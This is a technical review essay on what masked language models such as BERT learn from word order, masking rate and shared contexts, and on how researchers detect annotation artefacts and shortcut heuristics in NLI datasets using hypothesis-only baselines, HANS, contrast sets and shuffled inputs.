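Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, trained small BERT models on a language from White and Cotterell's *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (2021). A probabilistic grammar generates the sentences. Each rule expands one symbol into others with a probability that White and Cotterell set by hand. For example, one rule expands a sentence into a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.

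The words are made up but look like English. The particle "sub" follows a subject and "ob" follows an object, verbs come last, and each verb agrees with its subject in number. For instance, "Serds sub povicateda" means that several serds povicated. The vocabulary has 1,261 words, and the average sentence is 12.5 words long.

To find the true probabilities, Lasri and colleagues generated sentences, along with the probability of each, until they had covered more than 75% of the total probability. They then removed words and added up the probabilities of all the sentences that matched the remaining words in their positions. This gave the ordered probabilities, p_o. For the unordered probabilities, p_u, they first sorted the visible words alphabetically, which pooled all sentences with the same bag of visible words. The difference between the two is the information that order adds:

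KL(p_o ‖ p_u) = Σ p_o(y | x) log [ p_o(y | x) / p_u(y | x) ]

Here x is the visible context and y is what fills the gaps. The unordered probabilities already account for anything a predictor could guess about the original order from the words themselves, so a network can't eliminate this difference by reconstructing the sentence.

### One gap or several

With one word missing, the divergence was small. It grew as Lasri and colleagues removed more words.

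Suppose every sentence in an artificial language consists of an article, an adjective, a noun and a verb, with two equally likely choices for each: "a" or "the", "old" or "red", "dog" or "cat", "sleeps" or "runs". In "the red ___ sleeps", the bag of words {the, red, sleeps} is enough to show that the noun is missing. A predictor therefore gives "dog" and "cat" 50% each, whether or not it uses word order.

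In "the ___ ___ sleeps", the bag {the, sleeps} shows that an adjective and a noun are missing, but not which gap is which. A predictor with positions gives the two adjectives 50% each in the first gap and the two nouns 50% each in the second. A predictor without positions has to make the same prediction for both gaps, so it gives all four words 25% each. Its perplexity is 4 with two gaps, 6 with three and 8 with four, while the perplexity of the predictor with positions stays at 2.

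Lasri and colleagues trained one BERT model with position embeddings and one without for each number of missing words. The table gives their perplexities.

| Missing words | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With positions | 15.1 | 17.1 | 17.6 | 19.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
| Without positions | 20.1 | 41.9 | 55.5 | 70.6 | 93.6 | 107.5 |

The second row follows the pattern of the simpler language quite closely. Multiplying 20.1 by the number of gaps gives 40, 60, 81, 101 and 121 for two to six gaps. The actual values are mostly a little lower, as expected if some of the missing words belong to the same category and could trade places. Much of the damage may therefore come from confusing the gaps with one another. To avoid that, a network has to learn which kinds of word go where, a simple kind of grammar, but it doesn't have to work out who did what to whom.

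Word order still helps somewhat when only one word is missing, since perplexity is a third higher without position information. Agreement is a likely reason, because a bag of words does not show which noun is the subject.

The model with positions stayed close to the ordered probabilities however many words were missing, and the model without positions stayed close to the unordered ones. The model without positions had therefore learned roughly what can be learned from a bag of words, and its higher perplexity reflects missing information more than poor training. BERT's usual masking rate of 15% hides about two words in a sentence of this length, and perplexity is then already 2.5 times as high without positions as with them.

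### From the artificial grammar to natural text

Removing positions does even more damage in English. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained large RoBERTa models on passages of 128 tokens. Perplexity was 4.06 with learned positions and 147.18 without positions. At a masking rate of 15%, each passage has about 19 gaps that a model without positions can confuse, as Sinha and colleagues' no-position model did.

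Models that predict text from left to right hardly need position embeddings. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, leaving them out raised perplexity only from 13.05 to 13.10. Lasri and colleagues suggest that this may be because such models predict one word at a time. Haviv and colleagues instead propose that the network can work out a token's position from the number of tokens before it, because each token can draw only on those. Their tests support this. A classifier could predict positions from the middle layers about as well as in a model with position embeddings. Shuffling the words before a target also raised the loss from about 4 to about 11, which would not happen if the model ignored their order.

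White and Cotterell's grammar also differs from English in having almost no associations between particular words. It generates nouns without regard to the verb, so in an English version dogs would be no more likely than cats to bark. The visible words mostly indicate the category of the missing word. Because the language contains little of the co-occurrence that Sinha and colleagues think matters most, it cannot show how important co-occurrence is relative to word order in English.

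In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tried to make a more natural language. They derived a grammar of about 2.5 million rules from 500,000 parsed sentences from books, and worked out a formula for the exact probability of a masked word. The lowest possible perplexity on text generated from the grammar was 63.9, and small BERT-like models reached 71 to 72. A model of the same kind trained on the original book sentences reached 41.1. Real text evidently contains many clues that even this grammar loses, and they found that these include some preferences between words.

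Word order in the artificial language is also fixed, and Lasri and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for languages with freer word order. Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025) trained RoBERTa models from scratch in seven languages for *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*. The table compares models without positional encodings to models with relative ones, which encode how far apart two tokens are. The order score measures how freely subjects and objects change places, and 0 means the order is fixed.

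| Language | Order score | Parsing, with / without | Agreement, with / without | Topic, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.20 | 86.6 / 13.9 | 90 / 71 | 82 / 80 |
| Basque | 0.72 | 84.2 / 9.6 | 92 / 87 | 85 / 84 |
| Hungarian | 0.83 | 79.3 / 3.6 | 99 / 78 | 86 / 82 |
| Tamil | 0.94 | 62.4 / 16.1 | 96 / 93 | 83 / 76 |

The effect of removing position information depends more on the task than on the language. Parsing collapses in all four languages, while topic identification suffers much less. On agreement, Basque and Tamil lose little, as one might expect of languages with free word order, but Hungarian loses slightly more than English. Free word order may matter less than expected partly because the freedom usually applies to whole phrases. Tamil subjects and objects move around easily, but Tamil is the most consistent of the seven languages in whether a word comes before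 or after the word it depends on. The pieces of a long word also keep their order wherever the word appears.

Ghosh, Vashishth and colleagues (2024) had found in *A Morphology-Based Investigation of Positional Encodings* across 22 languages that positional encodings matter less when word forms are more complex. But they removed the encodings only after pre-training, so the models could still benefit from what they had learned with them. Tatariya and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem, but their models without positional encodings barely learned to fill gaps at all, and training settings designed for models with the encodings may have put them at a disadvantage.

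### Whether to hide more words

Lasri and colleagues suggest that hiding more words might lead networks to learn more about the structure of language. They cite Wettig, Gao and colleagues' *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022), which found that a large BERT model did slightly better with 40% of words hidden than with the usual 15%, scoring 84.5 rather than 84.2 on MNLI. With 80% hidden, perplexity exceeded 1,000, but the model still scored 80.8, compared with 61.5 without pre-training.

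The same experiments provide little evidence that the extra masking taught more grammar. On the sentence pairs in BLiMP, accuracy for most kinds of grammar was about the same at masking rates from 15% to 60%. For some, including the link between a question word and the gap it leaves ("what did she buy ___"), accuracy fell as the rate rose. The test masks one word at a time, which puts models trained at high rates at a disadvantage.

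A higher masking rate makes the network predict more words from less text. Wettig and colleagues also tested these two effects separately and found that making more predictions helped, while having less text mostly hurt. When the network predicted 40% of the words but lost only 5% of its input at a time, its MNLI score rose from 84.5 to 86.9. The advantage of heavier masking therefore seems to come from more predictions per passage, not from a harder task that requires more attention to word order. Heavier masking does remove some local clues, though. Raising the rate from 15% to 40% made it eight times as likely that a whole collocation such as "Hong Kong" would be masked.

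The benefit of extra practice should fade with enough training. Park and colleagues trained models until their scores stopped improving, and the lowest masking rates then worked best for classification. In their smallest model, the average GLUE score fell from 89.5 at a masking rate of 6% to 87.5 at 50%, while the document search score rose from 43.5 to 45.0. This pattern would be odd if heavy masking helped mainly by teaching word order, because search depends largely on topic.

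The number of missing words also affects what a model can learn from the loss about a corpus as a whole. In *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, Cai and Shi (2026) consider a corpus with distinct kinds of text, such as prose and code. Suppose 70% of it is prose, and a model predicts perfectly within each kind but treats them as equally common. If every word is masked, this error adds 0.082 to the loss. If the visible words make it 99.9% certain that the passage is prose, the error adds only about 0.0005. A model that always sees plenty of context can therefore have a nearly perfect loss and still be badly wrong about how common each kind of text is. Cai and Shi's main results assume a loss that, unlike BERT's, scores all the missing words jointly.

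### Synonyms with and without shared contexts

Lasri and colleagues used an artificial language to study word order. Chiang and Yogatama (2023), in *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits*, used one to test the other half of Sinha and colleagues' explanation, the distributional hypothesis. For two synonyms a and b, the hypothesis implies

p(context | a) ≈ p(context | b)

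The artificial language consists of synonym sets, each containing one a-word and one b-word. To produce a sequence, a program picks one of two Markov chains, random processes in which each item depends only on the one before. In each chain, a synonym set can lead to only two others, and these links differ between the chains. The selected chain produces a sequence of sets, and the program then chooses a word from each.

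Chiang and Yogatama made two versions of the pre-training corpus. In the first, the program chose between the a-word and the b-word at random, so synonyms had the same contexts. In the second, it used only a-words with the first chain and only b-words with the second. Both versions had the same kinds of meaning sequences, but nothing in the second version connected a word with its synonym.

They pre-trained a six-layer transformer on each version and fine-tuned it to detect whether certain meanings appeared in a certain order. Replacing a word with its synonym never changes the right answer. There were four test conditions:

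| Condition | Words | Chain | Change from A-D1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-D1 | a-words | First | None |
| B-D1 | b-words | First | New vocabulary |
| A-D2 | a-words | Second | New correlations between meanings |
| B-D2 | b-words | Second | Both |

When half the fine-tuning examples came from A-D1 and half from B-D2, the model pre-trained with shared contexts needed fewer examples than the model pre-trained without shared contexts. The first model could apply what it learned from a-words to b-words, while the second had to learn the task separately for each.

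Shared contexts also helped with new vocabulary. After fine-tuning on A-D1 alone, the model without shared contexts failed completely on b-words. The model with shared contexts had some success, but it did worse with more fine-tuning, perhaps because it lost information about which words were synonyms. Taking a tenth of the fine-tuning examples from B-D2 prevented this decline.

On A-D2, where the correlations between meanings changed, both pre-trained models did better than one without pre-training. The model with shared contexts did no better than the other, even though only it had seen a-words in the second chain during pre-training, so something about masked pre-training other than shared contexts must have helped.

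A-D2 is the condition closest to shortcut learning. Suppose the right answer depends on "rain", and "thunder" nearly always follows "rain" in the first chain. A classifier can do well there by detecting "thunder", but this rule fails in the second chain, where "thunder" follows other words. Knowing the synonyms of "thunder" would not help, because the classifier relies on the wrong meaning.

The results were less clear when each meaning corresponded to a phrase of one to three words. When a-phrases and b-phrases used the same vocabulary, as synonyms in a single natural language do, shared contexts did not make learning more efficient, and neither pre-trained model beat an untrained one on A-D2. With separate vocabularies and a tenth of the examples from B-D2, shared contexts helped on A-D2. The main findings are therefore best supported for single-word synonyms.

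### Synonyms in a real model

Chiang and Yogatama then looked for the same effect in BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2 and MNLI. If a classifier generalises because pre-training taught it which expressions are equivalent, replacing one expression with another should barely change its answers when the pre-trained model treats the two alike, and should change them more when it does not.

They took expressions from test examples, ranging from the word that most affected the classifier's answer to the whole example. They replaced single words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary of related words, and paraphrased longer expressions by translating them into German and back. They measured the change in the classifier's answer with total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If "positive" falls from 90% to 70% and "negative" rises from 10% to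 30%, the distance is 0.2.

To measure how similar the two expressions were in the pre-trained model, they put each into a short template with a gap, such as "___ is delicious" and "___ is tasty", and measured the distance between the model's predictions for the gap. The correlation between this distance and how much the classifier's answers changed was below 0.15 on both tasks, for every length of expression, so similarity measured this way accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in those changes.

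This is evidence against the idea that synonym knowledge fully explains how BERT generalises, but the measure is crude. One gap in one template covers few of the contexts in which an expression can appear. Some replacements also changed the meaning, as when "best soundtrack in years" became "best soundtrack in days". Chiang and Yogatama argue that such errors are harmless because the pre-trained model should also reflect the difference in meaning. But "years" and "days" appear in many of the same contexts, so a template may well not detect that difference.

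Synonymy may also be an unfavourable relation to test. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) found that language models capture it less well than other relations, particularly the one between general and specific terms, such as "animal" and "dog". The artificial language also leaves out a problem caused by opposites. "Delicious" and "awful" fit many of the same sentences about food, so similar contexts do not guarantee the same label in a sentiment task. Pre-training may help classifiers through relations like these or through facts about causes and effects, but Chiang and Yogatama tested neither.

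## Finding shortcuts with partial inputs and challenge examples

Interpreting a score on a task such as MNLI requires knowing how much of it a classifier could get from associations between words and labels. The classifier can learn these associations during fine-tuning, regardless of what it learned in pre-training.

### Clues from the people who wrote the data

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the hypotheses in MNLI and its predecessor, the 2015 Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI). Each worker received a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one definitely not true (contradiction). Given the premise "The museum reopened in May after a long renovation," a worker in a hurry might write "A building reopened," "The museum reopened because donors paid for the work," and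 "The museum never reopened." Each of these is a valid answer, but if thousands of workers write this way, vague nouns will predict entailment, "because" will predict neutral, and "never" will predict contradiction, regardless of the premise.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found traces of such habits in both datasets. Entailed hypotheses often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". Neutral ones added a purpose, a cause or an adjective like "tall". Contradictions used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". SNLI's premises are photo captions, and "sleeping" was another easy way to contradict them because it rules out almost any activity in a photo. Length was also a clue to the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens,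 while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

The instructions probably contributed. Their sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment mentioned animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most strongly tied to entailment in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues inferred the workers' habits from the finished sentences, without watching anyone write, but this match makes their explanation plausible.

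*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar clues in hypotheses written by language models instead of workers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models write hypotheses in similar ways.

### Classifiers that receive only the hypothesis

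Gururangan and colleagues tested how well the label can be predicted from the hypothesis alone by giving only the hypotheses to fastText, a simple program that uses words and pairs of neighbouring words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network that processes the words of the hypothesis in order. The table compares their accuracies with the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

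| Dataset | Most common label | fastText | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, genres in the training data | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Sinha and colleagues' RoBERTa model pre-trained on natural word order scored 86.1 on MNLI when given both sentences. FastText scored 53.9 when given only the hypothesis, so its margin above chance was about 39% of RoBERTa's. This helps explain why MNLI scores remain high even when word order is heavily disrupted in pre-training.

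A single word in the hypothesis was sometimes enough to predict the label. Poliak and colleagues found that in SNLI, all 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of those with "sleeping", while 93% of those with "tall" were neutral. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports similar cues, with "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" the strongest contradiction cues for a hypothesis-only model.

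A high hypothesis-only score can come from world knowledge or bad grammar as well as from careless writing. Poliak and colleagues' network beat always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. One of its best results, 86.6 against 65.4, came from hypotheses about the properties of participants in an event. The network could often predict that experts were sentient and that a campaign was not, which reflects knowledge about the world but bypasses the inference the task is meant to test. In another dataset, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and the network seemed to benefit from the resulting bad grammar.

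A dataset can still contain shortcuts when a classifier given partial inputs scores at chance. A stronger classifier might find subtler cues, and some cues depend on both sentences, such as how many words they share.

A hypothesis-only score shows that a cue exists, but the most common overreading is to take it as evidence that a model given both sentences uses that cue. To test whether models do, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which fastText classified correctly from the hypothesis, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, the small network that also did well on PAWS, scored 87.6% on the easy MNLI examples and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But a network that copied fastText's answers would score 100% on the easy examples and zero on the hard ones, so the premise must have contributed a good deal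 to DIIN's 64.1%. The 23.5-point gap is consistent with some reliance on the cues, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons.

### Testing a word against a label

Invented counts show how to check a single word. Take 30,000 hypotheses, 10,000 for each label. "Never" appears in 300 of them: 30 entailments, 60 neutral hypotheses and 210 contradictions. Its pointwise mutual information with "contradiction" is

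PMI = log [ (210/30,000) / ((300/30,000) × (10,000/30,000)) ] = log 2.1 = 0.74

"Never" thus appears in contradictions 2.1 times as often as it would if words and labels were unrelated. But PMI does not account for the amount of evidence. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, has a higher PMI of log 3, or 1.10, even though one in 27 words that occur three times would show this pattern by chance. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to every count, which lowers the rare word's PMI to about 0.02 and that of "never" to about 0.44.

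Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, used a significance test instead:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the share of the word's n occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, one third. For "never", z is (0.70 − 0.33) / 0.027, or 13.5. Because the test covers every word in the vocabulary, some words will look skewed by chance. The paper therefore divides the usual 1% significance threshold by SNLI's 28,000 words, so a word needs a z of about 5 to count as skewed.

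| Word (invented counts) | Occurrences | Share with one label | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | 300 | 70% contradiction | 0.74 | 13.5 |
| A rare word | 3 | 100% contradiction | 1.10 | 2.4 |
| "there" | 6,000 | 40% entailment | 0.18 | 11.0 |

The last row shows the kind of cue that ranking by PMI misses. In the real SNLI data, "there" had the highest z for entailment, and "for" and "to" had the highest for neutral.

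To test whether models learn these weaker cues, Gardner and colleagues gave fine-tuned models single words as their only input. ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT), fine-tuned on SNLI, gave "contradiction" a probability 12.5 points higher for the 50 words most skewed towards that label than for the 50 least skewed. For "entailment", the difference was 14.7 points. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the much smaller RTE dataset, showed a difference of only 2.2 points. This test gives more direct evidence that models use these cues than a hypothesis-only score does, though a model may treat a word differently on its own than in a sentence.

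Passing the threshold rules out luck but does not identify the cause. Whether a word passes also depends on the size of the dataset. For a task with two labels, Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer who, whenever a particular word appears with the "wrong" label, discards the example with probability r and draws another. The word then has the favoured label with probability 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, this is 67%, and 225 occurrences are enough for a z of 5. If r is only 0.1, it is 53%, and about 9,000 occurrences are needed. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the bias unchanged and makes it easier for both a statistician and a network to detect.

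### Arguments with the claim reversed

A stronger approach is to change the data so that the suspected cue stops working. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, did this for a task in which a model receives a claim and a reason and must choose between two warrants, which are assumptions that would connect the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

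BERT's best run out of 20 scored 77.0%, close to the 79.8% scored by people without training, and its median was 71.2%. Niven and Kao were suspicious because the task had only 1,210 training examples and seemed to require knowledge that BERT had not received. They found that exactly one warrant contained the word "not" in 64% of all the examples, and that this warrant was the right one in 61% of those examples. In the test set it was right only 52% of the time, so "not" alone can't explain much of BERT's score there, but other words also gave clues.

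In its best runs, BERT reached 71.2% with the warrants alone, 75.0% with the reason added and 73.2% with the claim added. Niven and Kao added the two gains, of about four and two points, to 71% and concluded that cues account for all of BERT's 77%. This is weak evidence because the sum combines the best runs of separately trained models and shows only what a model could achieve using cues.

Their second test, which is much better, adds a copy of each example with the claim negated, so that the other warrant becomes the right one. For example, the argument that Google is a harmful monopoly needs the assumption that other search engines redirect to it. Each word now appears equally often in right and wrong warrants, and a model that doesn't use the claim gets exactly one of each pair right. BERT, trained on the original arguments, averaged 50.4%, and its best run reached 53.3%.

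Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. Their result shows that BERT was not choosing the warrant that fitted the claim, but this could be due to a narrower fault, in which a model connects reasons with warrants but overlooks a "not" in the claim.

### HANS and its three heuristics

The cues so far are words, but McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for heuristics that compare the two sentences. They suspected that models call a hypothesis entailed if all its words appear in the premise. To test this, they built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set of 30,000 examples generated from templates. The heuristic gives the right answer for half of the examples and the wrong answer for the rest. HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", so chance accuracy is 50%. The table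 gives one failing example of each heuristic and the accuracy of a BERT model that was fine-tuned on MNLI and scored 84% on MNLI itself.

| Heuristic: accept a hypothesis that is | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
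| An unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
| A complete phrase or clause of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

Scores this far below 50% are more informative than scores near 50%, which could come from guessing. BERT almost always gave the answer that the heuristics predict. On sentences that merely swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT scored zero. By contrast, crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample, with similar scores for both kinds of example, and three linguists averaged 97%.

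In NLI, relying on lexical overlap amounts to treating a sentence as a bag of words, but McCoy and colleagues argue that BERT's failure doesn't show that it lacks information about word order. The same BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it probably had the information it needed. Training on MNLI did little to make it use that information, because only 261 training examples contradict the overlap heuristic, while 2,158 support it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with another simple rule.

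Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI's 392,702 brought BERT to 100% on every part of HANS. A bag-of-words network given the same data still scored only 26% on non-entailed overlap examples. The training data were therefore a large part of BERT's problem, though its perfect score may reflect memorised templates. To test for memorisation, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added examples. BERT then got all the subject–object swaps right without training on any, but scored zero on passive sentences that entailed the hypothesis, apparently because every passive in its extra training data was labelled "non-entailment".

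HANS can also exaggerate a model's reliance on word overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compared HANS with ordinary MNLI examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailments in HANS and 93.6% of those in the high-overlap MNLI examples. For BERT, the figures were 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, so a model can fail because it relies on overlap or because the construction is unfamiliar.

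### Later language models

Chatbots usually do these tasks from instructions, without fine-tuning on MNLI. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several chatbots on HANS and on MNLI hypotheses with an irrelevant statement attached, such as "and green is not red". The table gives accuracies without examples in the prompt, and the HANS scores are for non-entailment only.

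| Model | Ordinary MNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MNLI with added negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion weights | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 52.4 |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion weights | 54.3 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 54.6 |

GPT-4 did well on the reordered words that BERT failed on, but it still accepted about a quarter of the false subsequences. Asking it to reason step by step raised its constituent score to 94.0 and lowered its subsequence score to 61.3.

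The low scores of weaker models are harder to interpret, because every HANS hypothesis overlaps with its premise. A model that always answers "entailment" gets the same result as one that follows the heuristics. With three examples in its prompt, ChatGLM3-6B scored 100 on entailment and zero on non-entailment for all three heuristics. It also scored 35.6 on MNLI, which suggests that it gave nearly every input the same label.

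Part of GPT-4's 31-point drop with added negation evidently comes from the strangeness of the added text rather than the negation itself. Its score fell by 18 points when Yuan and colleagues instead padded the premises with repeated phrases such as "red is red", which contain no negation.

These models all date from 2023. Newer models have been tested on ANLI, a harder successor to MNLI whose writers tried to fool a model. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports average scores over ANLI's three rounds of 56.1% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, 75.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 77.9% for Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers. On MNLI, Qwen scored 88.9% and Grok scored 71.8%, which is lower than its ANLI score, but Grok was tested on only 400 examples per task. The gains since RoBERTa are large, but ANLI does not isolate particular heuristics, so we can't tell from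 these scores whether newer models still make the errors that HANS targets.

### Contrast sets and filtered data

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two ways of altering an example. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the label, like adding "and green is not red". A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should flip the label.

Contrast sets test how sensitive a model is to small but meaningful changes in its input. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that a dataset's makers edit examples from its test set by hand, usually so that the right answer changes. In a sentence about an astronaut's career, for instance, changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the order of events. Most of the sentence stays the same, including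 any artefacts, so a model that relies on those artefacts will tend to repeat its original answer. The editors do not check their changes against a model, so that the set does not just collect one model's weaknesses.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets, on which accuracy was up to 25% lower than on the original tests. Writing 1,000 examples took one person about a week. The paper also measures consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right. This measure is demanding, since a model that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get every example right in only 41% of sets of four. A low consistency score should therefore be compared with accuracy before it is attributed to a shortcut. A high score shows only that the model handled the edits that were tried, and the paper says that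 contrast sets can reveal a fault but cannot confirm that a model has none.

Edited examples can also serve as training data, but they do not automatically remove artefacts. *Competency Problems* shows that, under strong assumptions, edits remove the links between individual words and labels only if they flip the label about half the time. In a set of yes/no questions, edits flipped the label at a median rate of 43% per word, and nearly all the words lost their detectable link to a label. In a set of film reviews, every edit flipped the label, and such links remained as common as before.

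Adversarial filtering removes examples that a model finds easy, rather than adding new ones. WinoGrande did this with classifiers based on RoBERTa. If a new model does well on the unfiltered data but fails on the remaining examples, its success may have come from the easy ones. But mislabeled examples may also explain the failure, since they are likely to survive filtering when a good model's answer doesn't match the label. If the model succeeds on the remaining examples, it may have learned the task or found cues that the filter missed.

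Filtering can also create artefacts, as Gururangan and colleagues point out. Suppose it removes all 210 contradictions with "never" from the invented dataset. The remaining 90 hypotheses with "never" are all neutral or entailed, so "never" now rules out contradiction.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes the result as an arms race. On HellaSwag, a filtered test of choosing how a passage continues, the first models scored 47% and later ones 93%. On WinoGrande, scores rose from 79% to 90%. Schwartz and Stanovsky suspect that larger models keep finding smaller cues, though real progress could also explain the higher scores.

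### When a correlation counts as a shortcut

All of these methods need some idea of which regularities a model should not use. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, that in a test of language understanding, every label should be equally likely given any single word. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader does not decide on that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that a program for sorting reviews may well use it. Their standard is for tests of whether a machine understands how sentences express sentiment.

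Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different words alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a good review in "the pizza was amazing". Changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't affect the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. "Pizza" would stop predicting a good review among reviewers who dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as criticism. Eisenstein thinks the artefacts worth removing are words that predict the label even though changing them would not change the label.

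Eisenstein also shows how unnatural a fully balanced dataset would be. Suppose 90% of good reviews say "was great" and 10% say "wasn't bad", while 90% of bad reviews say "was bad" and 10% say "wasn't great". Then 90% of the reviews with "great" are good, even if the writers have no bias. For no word to predict the label, half of the good reviews would have to say "wasn't bad" and half of the bad ones "wasn't great". Even then, replacing "great" with "bad" would reverse a review's meaning.

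Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing single words doesn't remove every cue. Their toy training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can memorise the four pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs as well would leave these two-word examples with no information about the label. In longer texts, larger groups of words can still be cues, and balancing those too eventually leaves nothing to learn. They add that balancing also removes some useful knowledge, such as the expectation that people are happy to receive a gift, which readers rely on when a text doesn't say otherwise.

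If a shortcut is a rule that fails once an artefact is removed, a predictive word is not enough to establish one, which favours Eisenstein's view. This definition also makes shortcuts harder to find, because someone has to judge which changes to the input should matter, even after a significance test has identified candidate words.

Negation is the difficult case because it is both an artefact of how people wrote contradictions and a real part of what sentences mean. Joshi and colleagues distinguish between necessary and sufficient words. A word is necessary if changing it would probably change the label, and sufficient if adding it would probably produce the label. "Never" is often necessary. For example, "The museum never reopened" contradicts a premise that says the museum reopened, but it no longer does if "never" is deleted. "Never" is not sufficient, because "The museum never reopened"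 follows from "The museum closed for good". A model should change its answer when someone deletes "never", so that change is not evidence of a shortcut. A test for the shortcut has to keep "never" in the hypothesis and change the premise.

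## Predictions on shuffled and incomplete sentences

A contrast set replaces one meaningful sentence with another. A cruder test is to damage a sentence until a person could not answer the question about it, and check whether the classifier still gives the same answer. In an example from *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* by Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), the premise entails the hypothesis "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past", and a fine-tuned RoBERTa gave "entailment" a probability of 0.99. When the words of the hypothesis were put in alphabetical order ("back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the"), the probability was still 0.97.

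If a shuffled or incomplete sentence has no meaning, a classifier's prediction has to come from something else, such as individual words. This argument assumes that shuffling or removing words destroys the meaning and that the classifier treats the altered text much as it treats ordinary text.

The result also depends on which text researchers damage. Damaging only the test sentences shows how much a finished classifier relies on the missing information, but the classifier then sees text unlike anything in its training. Damaging only the fine-tuning sentences, as Sinha, Jia and colleagues did in one of their experiments, shows whether the remaining clues are enough to learn the task, although the network may have learned what is missing during pre-training. Damaging both makes the fine-tuning and test text alike, so the score estimates how well a network can predict the label from damaged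 text after training on it.

### Shuffling the test sentences

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on six GLUE tasks with two possible answers. They kept only test examples that the classifier got right, with equal numbers of each answer so that chance accuracy was 50%, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 76% and 89% on five of the tasks. The classifiers kept 51% of their above-chance accuracy on RTE, 66–68% on QQP, MRPC and SST-2, and 79% on QNLI.

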